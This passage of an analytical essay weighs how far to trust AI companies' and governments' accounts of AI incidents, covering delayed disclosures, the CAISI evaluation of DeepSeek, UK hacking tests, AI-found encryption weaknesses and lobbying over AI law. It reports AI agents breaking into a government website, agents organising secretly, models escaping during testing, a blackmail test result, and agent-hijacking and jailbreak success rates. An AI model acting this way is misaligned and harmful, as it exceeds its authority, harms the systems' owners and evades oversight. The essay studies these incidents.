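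Legal advice is the hardest explanation to assess, because outsiders rarely see it. OpenAI wrote in August that outside lawyers were key partners in its response and that the security company CrowdStrike was among the experts assisting them. Companies often hire investigators through their lawyers, partly hoping to keep the findings confidential if they are sued. This could explain the missing prompt, the careful phrasing about what the security team had discovered, and the refusal to answer Ryan and Casar. It explains the four weeks in August and September less well, because lawyers also worry about telling a victim too late, particularly where the law sets a deadline. Even if lawyers did recommend silence, the company decided whether to take their advice, and readers still lack the missing information.

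Even allowing for all this, three delays have no good excuse: OpenAI's four weeks before it emailed Services Australia, its silence about the wiki after July, and, unless Google had reasons it hasn't made public, the two months before the Journal's story. Disorganisation may explain some of them better than intent. A security team filing a break-in under "review findings" while the chief executive flies to meet the victim's government is at least as plausible as a conspiracy. As with NASA, whether the cause was disorganisation or intent matters for the remedy but much less for the victim.

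These cases are also strong evidence against the hype reading as a general account of what AI companies do. OpenAI had two frightening stories, one about a swarm of agents secretly organising on an abandoned website and the other about the first AI to hack a government by itself. If such stories sold models, OpenAI had a strong reason to publish both, yet it published neither until someone else had. A defender of the hype reading could reasonably reply that companies promote only the incidents that make them look responsible as well as powerful. But a company that selects incidents this way is already doing much of what the cover-up reading describes.

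The table probably misrepresents how often companies hide things, and it could err in either direction. Late disclosures attract more press than punctual ones, so the table may include too few punctual ones. But it can include only the late cases that somebody eventually exposed, so it may also include too few of those. The Nightingale Collective could reconstruct the wiki episode because the agents had left thousands of posts on a public site. An agent that only read a few files on a private server would leave outside researchers nothing to find, and unless the server's owner kept good logs, only the AI company would know.

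## Case histories: reports and warnings from governments

Governments can learn things about AI systems that journalists and outside researchers can't, because they test models themselves and receive private reports from companies. They might also seem more credible than the companies because they don't sell the models, but officials may want to promote their country's industry, protect secrets or please voters, and any of these aims can distort what they publish.

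### The DeepSeek evaluation

On 30 September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, released an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared them with three models from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and other agencies.

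The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI also tried to hijack AI agents by giving them malicious instructions while they worked for a user. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model followed these instructions 12 times as often as the American ones. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

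Some people understandably read the evaluation as trade policy. CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, and President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". He would probably have said much the same if the American lead had been narrow, so his remarks add almost no information to the evaluation's results.

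The 94% figure is the most convincing of these numbers, because NIST gave the rates for both sides and CAISI didn't pick DeepSeek's weakest model to get the result. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so a laboratory that suspects protectionism can try the same kind of attack. An agency that expects such checks has good reason not to lie, like a seller in Grossman's example who expects buyers to count the apples in the box.

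The hijacking figure is harder to interpret, because a ratio of 12 could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. NIST also reported that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. CAISI had four American models to choose from, so this comparison doesn't show that American models are generally cheaper. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, but a large percentage increase can start from a small base.

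The political slant is clearest in CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The finding may well be accurate, but CAISI tested for only one government's propaganda, and that choice of questions can bias a report even if every answer is measured honestly. A Chinese institute could design a similar test around Washington's claims.

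### The British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute had no British competitor to favour when it tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 2026, but it depended on Anthropic for early access, which a company could refuse after an unflattering report. A security institute may also gain from finding danger, because danger helps justify its budget. Evidence that Mythos was very good at hacking would have suited the institute and, according to those who see such warnings as hype, Anthropic too.

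The institute's method is therefore a better reason to believe its findings than its independence is. The institute tested different models on the same simulated attack, so readers could compare Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6. Critics also knew enough about the test's design to object that nobody was defending the network.

But the samples were small. The first version of Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts and the newer version in six, and two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much by chance about a quarter of the time. The newer version's success in a second simulated attack is therefore useful additional evidence that it is more capable.

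In August the institute reported that a Claude model had misbehaved on the live internet during the institute's own tests. The report was embarrassing for both Anthropic and the institute, so it is better evidence of candour than one that made either look good. Agreement between the British and American bodies should be treated with some caution, because NIST lists joint work by the two, and a test they shared counts only once as evidence.

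### A warning without its evidence

Encryption protects bank logins, private messages and software updates. Much of it relies on RSA or elliptic curves, two methods that are secure only as long as certain mathematical problems remain too hard to solve. A large quantum computer could break both, so governments have been moving to "post-quantum" methods built on different problems. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish the move, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

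On 2 December the NSA, the US agency that breaks foreign codes and protects classified systems, told the operators of those systems to speed up immediately. It wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption already in use, and that these, together with quantum computing, presented "a significant threat". Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher, calling such a warning "quite rare".

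The same day, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said jointly that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Officials did not identify an algorithm in either announcement.

These statements are compatible, although they sound contradictory. Officials who deny that a threat is both immediate and widespread leave open that it is one or the other. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) suggested that the attack might be barely practical, so only a few organisations could afford to run it. The NSA was also addressing people who guard classified networks, while the joint statement seems to have been meant for everyone else.

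Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies wrote that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public". This wording omits "widespread" but adds "to the public", which doesn't clearly cover a foreign ministry or a weapons manufacturer.

### Reading between the lines

Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, tried to work out what the officials had withheld. In its detailed advice, the NSA told operators to look for several unapproved algorithms, including most elliptic curves. The list included the popular 256-bit curves but not RSA or a larger curve called P-384, both of which the NSA accepted as stopgaps. Valsorda concluded that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. He also inferred that the attack works on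 ordinary computers, because the NSA mentioned no breakthrough in quantum computing.

The list is very weak evidence of what the AI companies had found. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA did not say anyone had broken these algorithms, and that it does not currently approve any of them for national security systems. An inventory of unapproved algorithms would probably have looked much the same whatever the companies had found.

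Valsorda's better clue is that the NSA allowed a hybrid encryption scheme, which combines an old method with a post-quantum one so that an attacker has to break both. The NSA had previously opposed such schemes, and apparently allowed this one because it was the quickest upgrade available. The reversal suggests real urgency, though it doesn't show which algorithm is in trouble.

Others also offered hints. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had been briefed and that people should assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, according to posts collected by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, recounts that Prince soon retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines. The security expert Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable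 source that the 256-bit curve P-256 was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use that word differently from most people. Valsorda had published his theory the day before, so Schneier's report supports it only if the source hadn't simply read it.

Readers had stronger grounds for believing that the companies had found something. British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery, and eight technology companies, including Apple and Microsoft, backed the American advice. Anthropic and OpenAI also moved up upgrades to their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. This expensive change of plans was more persuasive than stronger wording would have been, though both companies would have had to upgrade eventually.

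These confirmations are not independent. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". British officials may have learned of the discovery from the Americans, and two of the eight companies had made it themselves. A reader who counts each statement as separate evidence will be too confident, like one who counts several news stories based on the same press release.

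### The code-breakers' motives

Many cryptographers have good reason to distrust the NSA. Cook (2026) recalls in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the agency planted a secret weakness in the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. Schneier (2026) writes in *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that the agency's December advice to adopt post-quantum algorithms surprised him because they are relatively new. A suspicious reader could conclude that the NSA wanted everybody to switch to methods it already knew how to break.

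The NSA's acceptance of hybrids counts against this theory. An agency with a secret way into the new algorithms would want people to use them alone, because a hybrid keeps the protection of the old algorithms. That protection is worth less if the old algorithms really are failing, but the NSA still gave up a restriction that a saboteur would have wanted to keep.

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and exploited them. If it did, it could have spared everyone a rushed and expensive upgrade by disclosing them earlier. The public has no evidence either way. But that suspicion is about what the agency hid in the past, and it hardly weakens the agency's current advice. A code-breaking agency loses access when its targets improve their encryption, so the warning goes against one of its interests.

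The companies have interests here too. They argued in their joint statement that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) reports that they were pushing back against calls to restrict such work. A company facing those calls would want the danger to look real enough to justify the research but manageable enough for the company to be trusted with it. The statement presents the danger that way, but it could still be entirely true.

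### When secrecy is justified

The case for withholding the method is strong. A company can often fix an ordinary software flaw with one update, but weak encryption has to be replaced in a huge number of systems that nobody controls centrally. The NSA noted that some hardware may be impossible to update. If researchers published a working attack before most of these systems had replaced their encryption, attackers would benefit first.

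Withholding the algorithm's name is harder to defend. Knowing the name would help system owners decide what to replace first, and publishing it would reveal much less than publishing the method. But rival researchers would also learn where to look, and a capable AI model might need little more than that to find the method. Officials had already given rivals some help by revealing that a method existed.

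Secrecy of this kind probably won't last. If two companies found the weaknesses separately within months, others may find them too, and Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged that American laboratories are not the only ones. Secrecy can therefore give defenders some time, but this helps only if they act quickly.

It also did immediate harm. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity shares soared. Some people feared that banks were days from disaster. Others confused the secret discoveries with an unrelated result on post-quantum encryption that Anthropic had published on 30 November. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, might have cleared this up, but according to Soghoian its one statement was brief and hard to find, and didn't mention any particular algorithm.

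System owners could decide what to do without knowing which algorithm was weak. Suppose an emergency upgrade costs a company $1 million more than a planned one, and a break-in through its old encryption would cost $20 million. Hurrying is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a break-in by more than 5 percentage points. Soghoian's main worry is that hurried upgrades take important systems offline. If outages would cost another $3 million, the threshold rises to 20 points. The secrecy makes the decision harder, because a company can't estimate how much hurrying would lower its risk without knowing whether it uses the affected algorithm.

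Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. Their response is sound, because a lack of public evidence shows very little when officials withhold it, and quantum computers were already a reason to upgrade.

### A hoax, then a task force

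In mid-September 2026, less than three months before the encryption warning, the Associated Press reported that President Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". On 4 October he announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November, Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

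The "hoax" remark was about a forecast, so it did not contradict any report of an actual incident, including the Australian prime minister's announcement nine days later that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website. But a headline with "AI" and "hoax" in it encourages people to dismiss the break-ins along with the predictions. Headlines about blackmail similarly left out the conditions of Anthropic's test.

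Trump's denial was weak evidence even about extinction, because he wanted American companies to move fast and would probably have dismissed the fears whether or not they were well founded. His later acceptance of guardrails is more informative because it went against his earlier position. But he may have been responding to public opinion more than to the evidence. Polls in September showed that most Americans, including most Republicans, thought AI was developing too quickly.

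He may also have learned something in private. Anthropic and OpenAI told the government about the encryption weaknesses in "recent months", but they are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't tell whether officials knew about the weaknesses when Trump created the task force.

When officials call a danger a hoax and organise against AI risks a few weeks later, readers have reason to suspect that at least one position didn't depend much on evidence, unless the evidence changed in between. They also have reason to give official statements less weight when judging what a company reports. In practice, many people will probably believe the official they prefer. Because Trump called AI fears a hoax, his supporters may dismiss an accurate incident report and his opponents may accept an exaggerated one.

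The AP-NORC poll, which began ten days after the "hoax" remark, found a wide partisan gap in views on the pace of AI, but too much else had happened that summer to attribute the gap to one comment.

The earlier denial arguably makes the December warning more believable, because an administration that had played down AI risk and opposed strong regulation had little obvious reason to invent a weakness in the country's encryption. Like the convict's argument for tougher courts, the warning was hard to predict from the speaker's interests. But the agencies also promoted the industry while warning of the danger, as companies can, by praising American AI and crediting it with the "most significant and rapid technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution".

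After the warning, an unnamed US official told Caputo and colleagues, "People don't need to hoard food." That was presumably true, but the official was answering the wildest rumours and left out what a bank's security staff would want to know. The Cumbrian sheep farmers had faced a similar problem, although this time officials at least admitted that a weakness existed.

### Independence, method and secrecy

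A government report's independence is separate from the strength of its evidence. CAISI was not independent of American commercial policy, but outsiders can check much of its work on DeepSeek because the models are public. The British institute had more distance from the companies' commercial interests, but it made only ten attempts at a simulated attack, which is a small sample. Independence mainly protects against a slanted choice of subjects and wording, and it can't make up for a poor test. The tester's motives matter much less when others can repeat the test.

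When findings are secret, readers can't repeat the test, so they have to rely more on who is speaking and what the speaker has to lose. Independent reviewers would therefore have been most valuable for the encryption warning. Officials could have let a few named cryptographers with no ties to the agencies or AI companies read the findings and say publicly whether the warning was proportionate, without revealing the algorithm. Anthropic had already shown its unrelated November result to an outside panel before publishing it. But as Soghoian understands it, the experts who know about the secret findings had to promise silence and risk losing access to further information if they break that promise.

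## Lobbying records and the charge of regulatory capture

Some critics think companies publish frightening reports to influence government rules on AI. This is easier to check than most claims about motive, because lobbying leaves a record of letters, endorsements and donations.

### Bootleggers, Baptists and the burden of proof

The economist George Stigler gave capture theory its standard form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, although many people assumed that governments imposed it to protect the public from the industry. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth millions to each of a few firms while costing each customer a few dollars, so the firms lobby hard and the customers hardly notice. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the US airline business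 and never approved a new major carrier in 40 years, as The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) points out.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) added moral motives to the account of regulatory capture. Baptists in the American South campaigned for laws against Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from these laws because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for laws that also benefited the bootleggers. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied this to AI in a 2023 essay, casting people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists and chief executives who want protection from competitors as the bootleggers.

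In Bruce Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" model, bootleggers profit from limits on alcohol sales that Baptists sincerely support, and alcohol may be as harmful as the Baptists say. Proof that a company profits from a rule therefore doesn't show that the company invented the danger.

To show that a disclosure is disguised lobbying, a critic must establish that the company asked for a particular rule, that the rule would help it against its rivals, and that the company published or shaped the disclosure to get the rule.

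How much a large company gains from a safety law depends on the law's details. Suppose a law costs every company $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion and 10% for a start-up with revenue of $50 million, so the large company might welcome the law. If the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, the start-up pays nothing, and the large company keeps only a small advantage over companies just above the threshold, which pay about 1% of revenue.

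The link between a company's lobbying and its disclosure is usually the hardest part of the charge to prove. AI companies are always lobbying about something, so almost any disclosure will come out around the time of a bill or a hearing. A company citing the disclosure when it asks for a rule is better evidence than timing, although it might have published the disclosure anyway.

### What the companies asked the states for

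California's SB 1047 would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to adopt safety plans, and would have made them liable for some catastrophic harms. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it in 2024. OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal, and Meta argued that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models, whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic asked for amendments, including one that removed the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. After the legislature adopted many of these, Dario Amodei wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though Anthropic wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill.

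Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported the bill, and neither worked for an AI company at the time. The companies wanted less regulation than these two did, but they should have wanted at least as much if they had been using fear to obtain strict rules.

Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It is mainly about transparency, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million. Anthropic endorsed it a few days before the legislature passed it. OpenAI had asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European standards instead. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group partly funded by Google, criticised the law. Meta called it a positive step after Newsom signed it.

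New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, another safety law for large developers, in June 2025. Jack Clark of Anthropic criticised that version, partly because he thought its fines could hurt smaller companies. A company trying to drive start-ups out of business would have had no reason to raise that concern. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the law in December, after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's. The AI Alliance, a group founded by Meta and IBM, had campaigned against it.

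The lobbying interpretation depends on Anthropic having asked for rules. It did, but those rules would give it only a small advantage over its rivals. Anthropic already published system cards and a safety policy, so a law requiring everyone to do so would be less of a burden on it than on a rival that had neither, but its largest rivals mostly had both.

### The blackmail test goes to Washington

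On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Anthropic published the blackmail result for Claude Opus 4 on the same day. Anthropic had announced its developer conference for that date weeks earlier, before anyone knew when the House would vote, so the timing is less suspicious than it looks.

Better evidence for the lobbying reading came on 5 June, when Amodei published an opinion article in the New York Times against the ten-year ban. The article opened with the blackmail scenario and asked Congress for a national transparency standard. The public record offers no clearer link between a disclosure and a policy request. It proves that Anthropic used the result in its lobbying, but not that the company ran or published the test for that purpose.

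The article also cited worrying results from OpenAI and Google, so it presented the danger as less specific to Anthropic than a marketing department might have wanted. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

OpenAI, Google and Meta had all asked the White House that spring for federal rules that would override state ones (pre-emption). In December 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that state-by-state regulation would halt the industry. Most of the industry's lobbying on this question therefore tried to remove rules, and frightening the public does little to help a company achieve that.

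For a 2024 study of how the AI industry influences policy, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily over others. They named agenda-setting as a channel of influence in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, and information management in nine. Information management affects disclosures because companies decide which facts about their models officials see. The interviews can't measure how much influence companies gain through each channel, and most of the events in this dispute happened after the study.

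A newer argument is closer to the charge against Anthropic. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of a 2025 paper in *AI & Society*, safety rules are particularly vulnerable to capture because powerful incumbents can exploit them for economic or political advantage. This worry and the experts' worry about weak rules can both be right, about different companies or about one company at different times. Sam Altman asked the Senate in May 2023 to create an agency that would license powerful models, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Anthropic's amendments to SB 1047 fit the worry about weak rules better than they fit a plan to burden competitors.

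### Money in the 2026 election

The companies' political donations followed the same division. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections), wants one federal law to override state AI laws. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists its main donors as Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who together gave $25 million. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the network's aims as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who pushed them. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, whose network supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta set up its own super PACs, and the New York Times reported in February that the company planned to spend $65 million on state races.

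*An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) traces the spending to competing visions within the industry. The biggest battle was over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) to support or oppose him, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Bores lost in June. OpenAI had welcomed his law six months earlier, while its president, Brockman, was funding the campaign against him. Brockman used his own money, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI's welcome was insincere, but the company's statements and its president's donations are both relevant to what its leaders prefer.

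Gage counts $44.4 million in reported spending by the safety and populist groups and $27.9 million by groups on the other side. These totals may be misleading, because Bot Mutiny reports that Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. If about $17 million of that money went to campaigning that the totals leave out, the two sides spent roughly the same.

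Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans whom the AI super PACs backed lost in November. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's "anti-regulatory efforts", an odd phrase given that an AI company helps to fund the group. The claim also probably gave Public First too much credit. Hashim (2026) argues in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats won almost everywhere, and that AI doesn't seem to have decided many votes outside local races and ballot measures.

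| Company | State safety bills | Federal pre-emption | 2026 election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought a weaker SB 1047, then mildly favoured it; endorsed SB 53; welcomed the final RAISE Act | Opposed the ten-year ban; wanted a national transparency standard | $20 million to Public First Action |
| OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047; wanted other ways to comply with SB 53; welcomed the final RAISE Act | In favour | $25 million to Leading the Future from its president and his wife |
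| Google | Opposed SB 1047 | In favour | Not among Leading the Future's main donors |
| Meta | Opposed SB 1047; praised SB 53 once signed; co-founded a group that fought the RAISE Act | In favour | Its own super PACs |
| Nvidia | No prominent part | In favour, according to Huang's remarks | Not among Leading the Future's main donors |

### David Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025, David Sacks replied to an essay in which Clark had described his own fear of AI. Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing a strategy of regulatory capture "based on fear-mongering" and said the company was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

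Amodei answered a week later, pointing out that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. The exemption is a strong point, but the point about customers is weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic could want start-ups to buy its models while hoping that none of them trains a competing one.

The record gives little support to Sacks's claim about responsibility. State Senator Scott Wiener and outside safety groups started SB 1047, and Anthropic helped to weaken it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 when the bill had almost passed. Many other state bills in 2025 covered subjects such as deepfakes and hiring software, on which Anthropic was not the leading voice.

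Safety advocates questioned Sacks's motives in turn. In *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, suggested that Sacks was concerned because the safety movement was growing and people wanted to hold companies accountable. That may be true, but like Sacks's accusation, it doesn't help a reader judge whether SB 53 is a good law.

In July 2026 Sacks made a more specific charge, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He argued that treating Chinese open models as tainted by intellectual property theft would cripple American developers who build on them, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". The benefit to Anthropic is obvious, because it sells access to closed models and free ones compete with them. But Sacks still needed evidence that Anthropic had asked for a ban.

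### One break-in, several policies

By then the Hugging Face incident had given everyone in this argument new evidence to cite. The day before OpenAI's announcement, Axios had reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on leading Chinese models. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, describes what followed. On 24 July, three days after the announcement, Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and others published an open letter urging the government not to ban open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed later. On 27 July Nvidia and dozens of other companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to build open tools for cyber defence. Anthropic did not sign the letter or join the alliance.

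Supporters of open models had a good example to cite. Hugging Face said it could detect the intrusion only with a Chinese open-weight model, after a closed one had refused to help. Nvidia concluded that defenders need AI they can inspect and run on their own machines, which would very often contain Nvidia's chips.

AI safety advocates drew the opposite lesson. Open models are widely thought to be three to six months behind the best closed ones, people can sometimes remove their safeguards, and nobody can withdraw a model once thousands have downloaded it. Amodei said he had never called for a ban on open models and would not support one. He wanted the government to test all models above a certain capability level, open or closed, before release.

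The incident supports each of these policies less than its advocates suggested. OpenAI's models were closed, so the break-in is evidence about open models only if they soon reach the same ability. Hugging Face's trouble with the closed model shows that safeguards can obstruct a defender, but a company can fix that by giving trusted defenders special access, as OpenAI then did for Hugging Face. Amodei's proposal would need to combine testing with rules for containing the models. OpenAI's models broke out while the company was testing them before release, so a law that only required more testing would not have prevented the attack and could create more occasions for one.

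Yann LeCun treated Anthropic's November 2025 espionage report as part of a campaign against open models. But the incident was a poor argument for banning them, because the hackers had used Claude, a closed model that Anthropic could monitor. A company seeking a ban could still argue that nobody would have caught the hackers if they had used an open model.

Nobody in the dispute over the Hugging Face incident denied that the break-in happened. Nvidia and Meta had good reason to play down a frightening event that might lead to new restrictions, but they based their arguments on it. Readers can be fairly confident of facts accepted by parties who want opposite laws, while still distrusting everyone's conclusions.

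### Permission to slow down together

The case for reading disclosures as lobbying is stronger in September 2026, when Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks replied that they were free to slow down but should stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and for an approval process that would override product liability.

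Critics with very different politics agreed with Sacks about the antitrust exemption or about who should write the rules. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse and proposed another way to organise safety talks. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, argued that letting the people who build AI decide how to govern it was a more immediate danger than extinction. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thought Trump foolish to reject regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Sacks and Noah both object to capture but disagree greatly about the remedy. Sacks wants courts and customers to discipline the companies, while Noah wants the government to do it.

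This time the request and the warning came together, so critics don't have to guess at the link. The companies could also plausibly benefit, since agreeing to limit development lets them spend less on it. US antitrust law has good reason to treat agreements between competitors to limit output with great suspicion.

But the companies also have a respectable reason to ask for a pause that binds everybody. Sacks is right that each could slow down alone, but a competitor would then overtake it. If open models are three to six months behind, even a joint six-month pause by the leaders would erase most or all of their lead, which makes an offer to pause on those terms more believable. Only a pause that binds everybody would do much about the danger, but it would also protect the leaders' position and so look like a cartel.

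The terms of an antitrust exemption are better evidence of whether companies seek regulatory capture than the speeches made for it. A short exemption that covered only safety measures, required officials to be present and barred agreements on prices, customers or new entrants would be of little use to a cartel. If the companies refused such terms and held out for broader ones, the charge of capture would be much stronger.

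An industry could become more concentrated without anyone planning it. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is already driving decisions that leave AI less transparent and in fewer hands. If that is right, the policy is bad even if everyone who asked for it was honest. Proof of Amodei's sincerity wouldn't answer the article's claim, because the claim is about the policy's effects.

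### Alexander's three arguments

Alexander calls regulatory capture the most popular of the corporate-plot stories and thinks all of them are clearly false. He gives three arguments for that conclusion in his October 2026 essay, some stronger than others.

He begins with experts who have no tie to the companies. He cites surveys that found widespread concern among researchers, as well as people who gave up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this put about $2 million in shares at risk. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought it was gambling with people's lives, and he probably also gave up millions of dollars in shares.

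This is strong evidence that companies did not invent the fear. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that the insiders believe what they say but denies that this is a reason to believe them. He also objects that practically all of the AI safety community belongs to the Rationalist movement, an online community with its own long-standing ideas about superintelligence. If so, people who have left the companies may still share assumptions with those who stayed, and a reader shouldn't count them as independent witnesses. The objection is much weaker against Hinton, Bengio or a survey of academics.

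Even fully independent experts wouldn't refute the charge of capture. Their warnings would rebut the claim that the danger is fabricated, but not the claim that some companies would profit from the remedy. In Yandle's account, the bootleggers need sincere Baptists, because no politician would pass the law on the bootleggers' word alone.

Alexander treats LeCun less fairly than the other experts. He notes in passing that LeCun, who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. That invites readers to discount LeCun's view because of his interests, and the rest of the essay opposes that kind of reasoning.

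The argument from history is better. Alexander links to a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion in which Amodei, who did not yet work in technology, debated the risk from superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he hoped AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety. The same year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley told the New Yorker that Brockman kept returning to the question of how to raise more money and win.

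Amodei wanted laboratories to cooperate four years before Anthropic existed, so he can't have thought of the idea behind the antitrust request to protect the company. Brockman's donations in 2026 are also consistent with what Hedley remembers of him. But a long-held belief can become profitable. A Baptist who inherits a bootlegging business may still believe that drinking is wicked, but will find it much easier to support a Sunday closing law than one that also sends bootleggers to prison. We can't infer from sincerity in 2013 how Anthropic chose between two versions of a bill in 2024.

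In a transcript on openparliament.ca, David Krueger, an AI researcher who testified in Canada's Parliament, says the idea that these concerns are a public relations stunt is "demonstrably false" because they go back decades. He adds that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, but he thinks they are mainly desperate for someone to defuse a race they don't believe they can stop themselves.

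Alexander's remaining argument is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb", because a company that frightens lawmakers can't control what they do next. Suppose a company would gain 10 units from a rule that hurts its rivals and lose 20 from a rule that hurts the company itself. Frightening lawmakers then benefits the company on average only if the first rule is more than twice as likely as the second. Anthropic faced something like the second in June 2026, when the government put export controls on its newest models.

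However, companies do sometimes adopt foolish plans, and a plan's bad result doesn't show that nobody made it. Alexander's arguments also count against a large scheme but hardly against a small one. Inventing the risk of extinction to win a licensing law would be wildly reckless, whereas a company risks almost nothing by mentioning a true and alarming test result in a newspaper article two weeks after publishing it, and doing so might help.

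### Jensen Huang's interests

People who dismiss the warnings have interests as well. In a September 2026 CBS interview, reported by Hong (2026) in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, Huang put the chance that the world would end by 2030 at zero. He said the warnings made no sense to him coming from the people building AI, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". Huang infers this because he finds the position baffling. Krueger explains the same behaviour without a hidden motive, since people can build something they fear if they expect others to build it anyway.

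Huang also claimed that the companies were asking for relief from existing laws, not for more laws. This was a fair description of the antitrust request, but it was wrong about Amodei's proposal for compulsory government testing, which would be a new law.

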